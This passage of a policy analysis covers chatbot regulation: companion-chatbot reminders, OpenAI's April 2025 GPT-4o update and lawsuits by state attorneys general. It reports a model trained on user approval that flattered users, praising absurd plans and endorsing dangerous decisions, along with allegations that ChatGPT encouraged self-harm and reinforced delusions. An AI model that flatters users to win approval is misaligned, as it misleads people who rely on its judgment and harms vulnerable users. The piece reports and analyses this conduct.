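The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025), an analysis written before the final vote, says SB 243 is meant to address "emotional manipulation risks", particularly in how chatbots respond to suicidal users. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* connects the bill to growing public concern and to federal investigations of chatbot policies. Repeating the notice that a chatbot is a program, which the EU generally requires only once, presumably helps because people can forget this as they talk. A teenager who has spent four hours talking to a chatbot he sees as a friend may need the reminder, and a pause gives him a chance to stop.

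Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue in *Reminders That Chatbots Are Not Human Are Risky* (2026) that these reminders may do harm. People who seek out a companion chatbot already know it is not human, and some confide in it because it is not a person who could judge them. Reminding someone who has no other source of support may deepen their isolation. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo worry most about users who are already in distress, and want research on when reminders help and when operators should pause them.

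Their article reviews earlier studies and reports no new trial. The closest experiments give their argument some support. The AI label that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested added little to what people already knew, and a reminder may add just as little. Rubin and colleagues' results on empathy suggest that emphasizing that a reply comes from an AI could also make it less comforting. But both studies covered single exchanges or short conversations, not the third hour of a conversation with a companion the person had known for months.

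According to OpenAI, teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, so most of them will never see a reminder that appears after three hours. Someone who talks to a companion chatbot for two hours and fifty minutes every night won't see one either, though in New York they will get a notice at the start. The three-hour reminder reaches only the heaviest users, who need it most if the legislators are right, but are most at risk from it if Laestadius and Campos-Castillo are right.

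A trial could settle much of this by randomly giving heavy users of companion apps no reminder, a reminder that the companion is not human, a suggestion to take a break, or both messages. California's reminder for minors combines the two messages, and a break might help even if being told that the companion is not human does not. Researchers would have to recruit isolated people deliberately. If 0.15% of users are strongly attached, a trial of 1,000 ordinary users would include one or two of them, and any harm to them would barely change the average.

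Until someone runs such a trial, the suggestion to take a break seems the safer part of the message. It does not tell lonely users that their companion cannot care about them, and operators can easily measure its effect by checking whether people stop chatting.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

Users' attachment to a chatbot is also a poor measure of its quality, as OpenAI discovered after it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on April 25, 2025. Within days, users were posting examples of the chatbot praising absurd business plans and endorsing dangerous decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

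In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to approve of agreement, and the new reward weakened the signals that had kept flattery in check. The update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their impression, and it released the update.

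Suppose a user asks about 100 plans, of which 60 are good and 40 are bad. An honest but imperfect model endorses most of the good ones and a few of the bad ones, while a flattering model endorses nearly everything:

| | Good plans endorsed | Bad plans endorsed | Chance that an endorsed plan is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest model | 54 of 60 | 8 of 40 | 87% |
| Flattering model | 59 of 60 | 36 of 40 | 62% |

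The user hears "yes" 95 times from the flattering model and 62 times from the honest one, so he may well give the flattering model more thumbs-up. But he learns almost nothing from its approval, since 60% of his plans were good to begin with. These figures are invented, and OpenAI did not publish comparable ones for GPT-4o. The GPT-4o episode does show that a model can have a serious fault despite favourable user ratings and good scores on standard tests, as one would expect from the experiment by Naveed and Fain.

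Encouragingly, users noticed the flattery and complained, and OpenAI reversed the change within days. But they noticed because the change was sudden and crude. A model that became slightly more flattering every month might never provoke the same reaction. Many users also remained attached to GPT-4o after the worst of the flattery had gone. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people protested that the company restored it for paying customers.

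### How consumer-protection law reaches misplaced trust

Every US state has a law against unfair or deceptive business practices. A claim is generally deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decision to buy or use a product. The state usually doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. These laws apply to chatbots without amendment; in the words of EPIC, a privacy organisation, "No law has an AI exemption."

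Unlike the other rules on trustworthy AI, this approach compares what a company encourages people to believe with what its product does. A chatbot that is right 80% of the time breaks no consumer law if its maker discloses that accuracy rate, but presenting it as an expert could be deceptive. Lawyers in false-advertising cases often use surveys to show how consumers understood a claim, so a trial could produce evidence about users' beliefs that NIST and the EU do not ask companies to collect.

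States can also sue over unfair practices. A practice can be unfair, even when no statement is false, if it causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid. States could use this rule to challenge a chatbot designed to win trust through flattery, but they would have to show the harm.

The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026), filed on June 1, makes the comparison in two consecutive parts. The first argues that OpenAI markets ChatGPT as "Trustworthy, Reliable, and Safe", and the second that it is neither reliable nor trustworthy. The first part describes advertisements in which ChatGPT helps run a 2,000-acre farm and a family tamale business, posts about using it to manage health care, and chief executive Sam Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". According to the complaint, the advertisements do not disclose that ChatGPT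 can make mistakes.

The evidence of unreliability is less careful. Florida cites an international study led by broadcasters in which AI assistants misrepresented the news about 45% of the time. That figure covers several companies' assistants and counts poor sourcing as well as false statements, so it is not ChatGPT's error rate on news, let alone on farming. The complaint also quotes wild claims from a review of 47,000 conversations, which show that ChatGPT has said such things but not how often.

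OpenAI has some obvious defences. Courts allow some puffery, meaning vague praise that no reasonable buyer takes literally, and "Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" might qualify. ChatGPT has also long displayed a warning near the text box that it can make mistakes. A court would have to decide whether that warning corrects the impression left by the advertising. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, despite a similar warning, people often followed a model that was always wrong.

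It is also hard to blame advertisements for overreliance because, in the Reddit posts that Pessianzadeh and colleagues studied, people most often gave their own experience as the reason for trusting AI. A fluent, confident reply is persuasive even to someone who has seen no advertising. An order to change the advertising might therefore leave most misplaced trust unchanged. Specific safety claims to parents are a stronger target, because parents often decide whether a child may use a product without using it much themselves.

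### The suits by state attorneys general

Eight states sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the states filed in their own courts but coordinated the suits, which share lawyers and long identical passages. All but Arizona have Republican attorneys general, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

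The main claim is that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful, particularly to children. A parallel claim is that it falsely called them "trustworthy and reliable". The states allege that ChatGPT has:

- encouraged or failed to discourage suicide and violence
- given dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice
- reinforced paranoia and delusions
- collected children's data without proper consent

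They also argue that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and seemingly compassionate to win users' trust and keep them talking. Bernard and Hendrix note that the states treat sycophancy as evidence of manipulation. A ruling that agreed with the states would go further than the EU's ban on manipulation, which would rarely apply to ordinary flattery. The GPT-4o episode could help either side, because it shows that OpenAI knew by May 2025 that rewarding approval could produce flattery, but also that it quickly withdrew the update and published an explanation.

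OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, but acknowledged that no system can be perfect. In August it introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which has stricter safeguards. The company said it wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". An order against OpenAI would not bind its competitors, but a large case can influence them. Levy reports that Meta urged its competitors to adopt similar measures after it agreed in August to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety on its social networks.

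Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the eight states want civil penalties, damages and orders requiring OpenAI to change ChatGPT. Some also ask the courts to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values. This request has little to do with what consumers believed about ChatGPT, so a judge may doubt that a law on deceptive trade is the right basis for it.

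Florida's case is the furthest along. It has ten counts, including negligence and public nuisance, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. The first dispute was over which court should hear the case, as described in Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*. OpenAI moved the case to federal court on July 2, arguing that one count depended on the federal law on children's online privacy. Florida called the move "preposterous". *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026) reports that a federal judge had sent the case back by mid-September. The ruling did not decide the merits of Florida's claims.

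On September 28, Florida asked the state court for a temporary injunction that would keep minors off ChatGPT and stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails while the case continues (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). The state's original complaint also seeks an order against describing ChatGPT as safe.

More states have sued since October. Texas sued OpenAI and Altman over harmful advice and a chatbot that the state calls addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, alleging that it made deceptive statements about safety, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

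A broader investigation could matter more than any single suit. On June 12, New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of 42 states, covering advertising, sycophancy, the treatment of minors and older people, and how the company keeps users engaged (Harvey, 2026, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*). OpenAI has confirmed that it is working with the attorneys general (Miller, 2026, *US state AGs' probe into ChatGPT adds to growing legal pressure*). If its internal records include tests of how users respond to wrong or flattering answers, the states may learn more about calibration at OpenAI than any of the regulations would have required the company to disclose.

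The people who were harmed do not necessarily receive money from a state's suit, but they can bring their own cases, and dozens have. Four more people sued in San Francisco on the same day as the eight states, and their lawyers expect those suits to join earlier ones that California's courts are handling together. A user who only lost time to a confabulated answer is unlikely to find a lawyer, so most cases about misplaced trust that reach court will involve serious harm.
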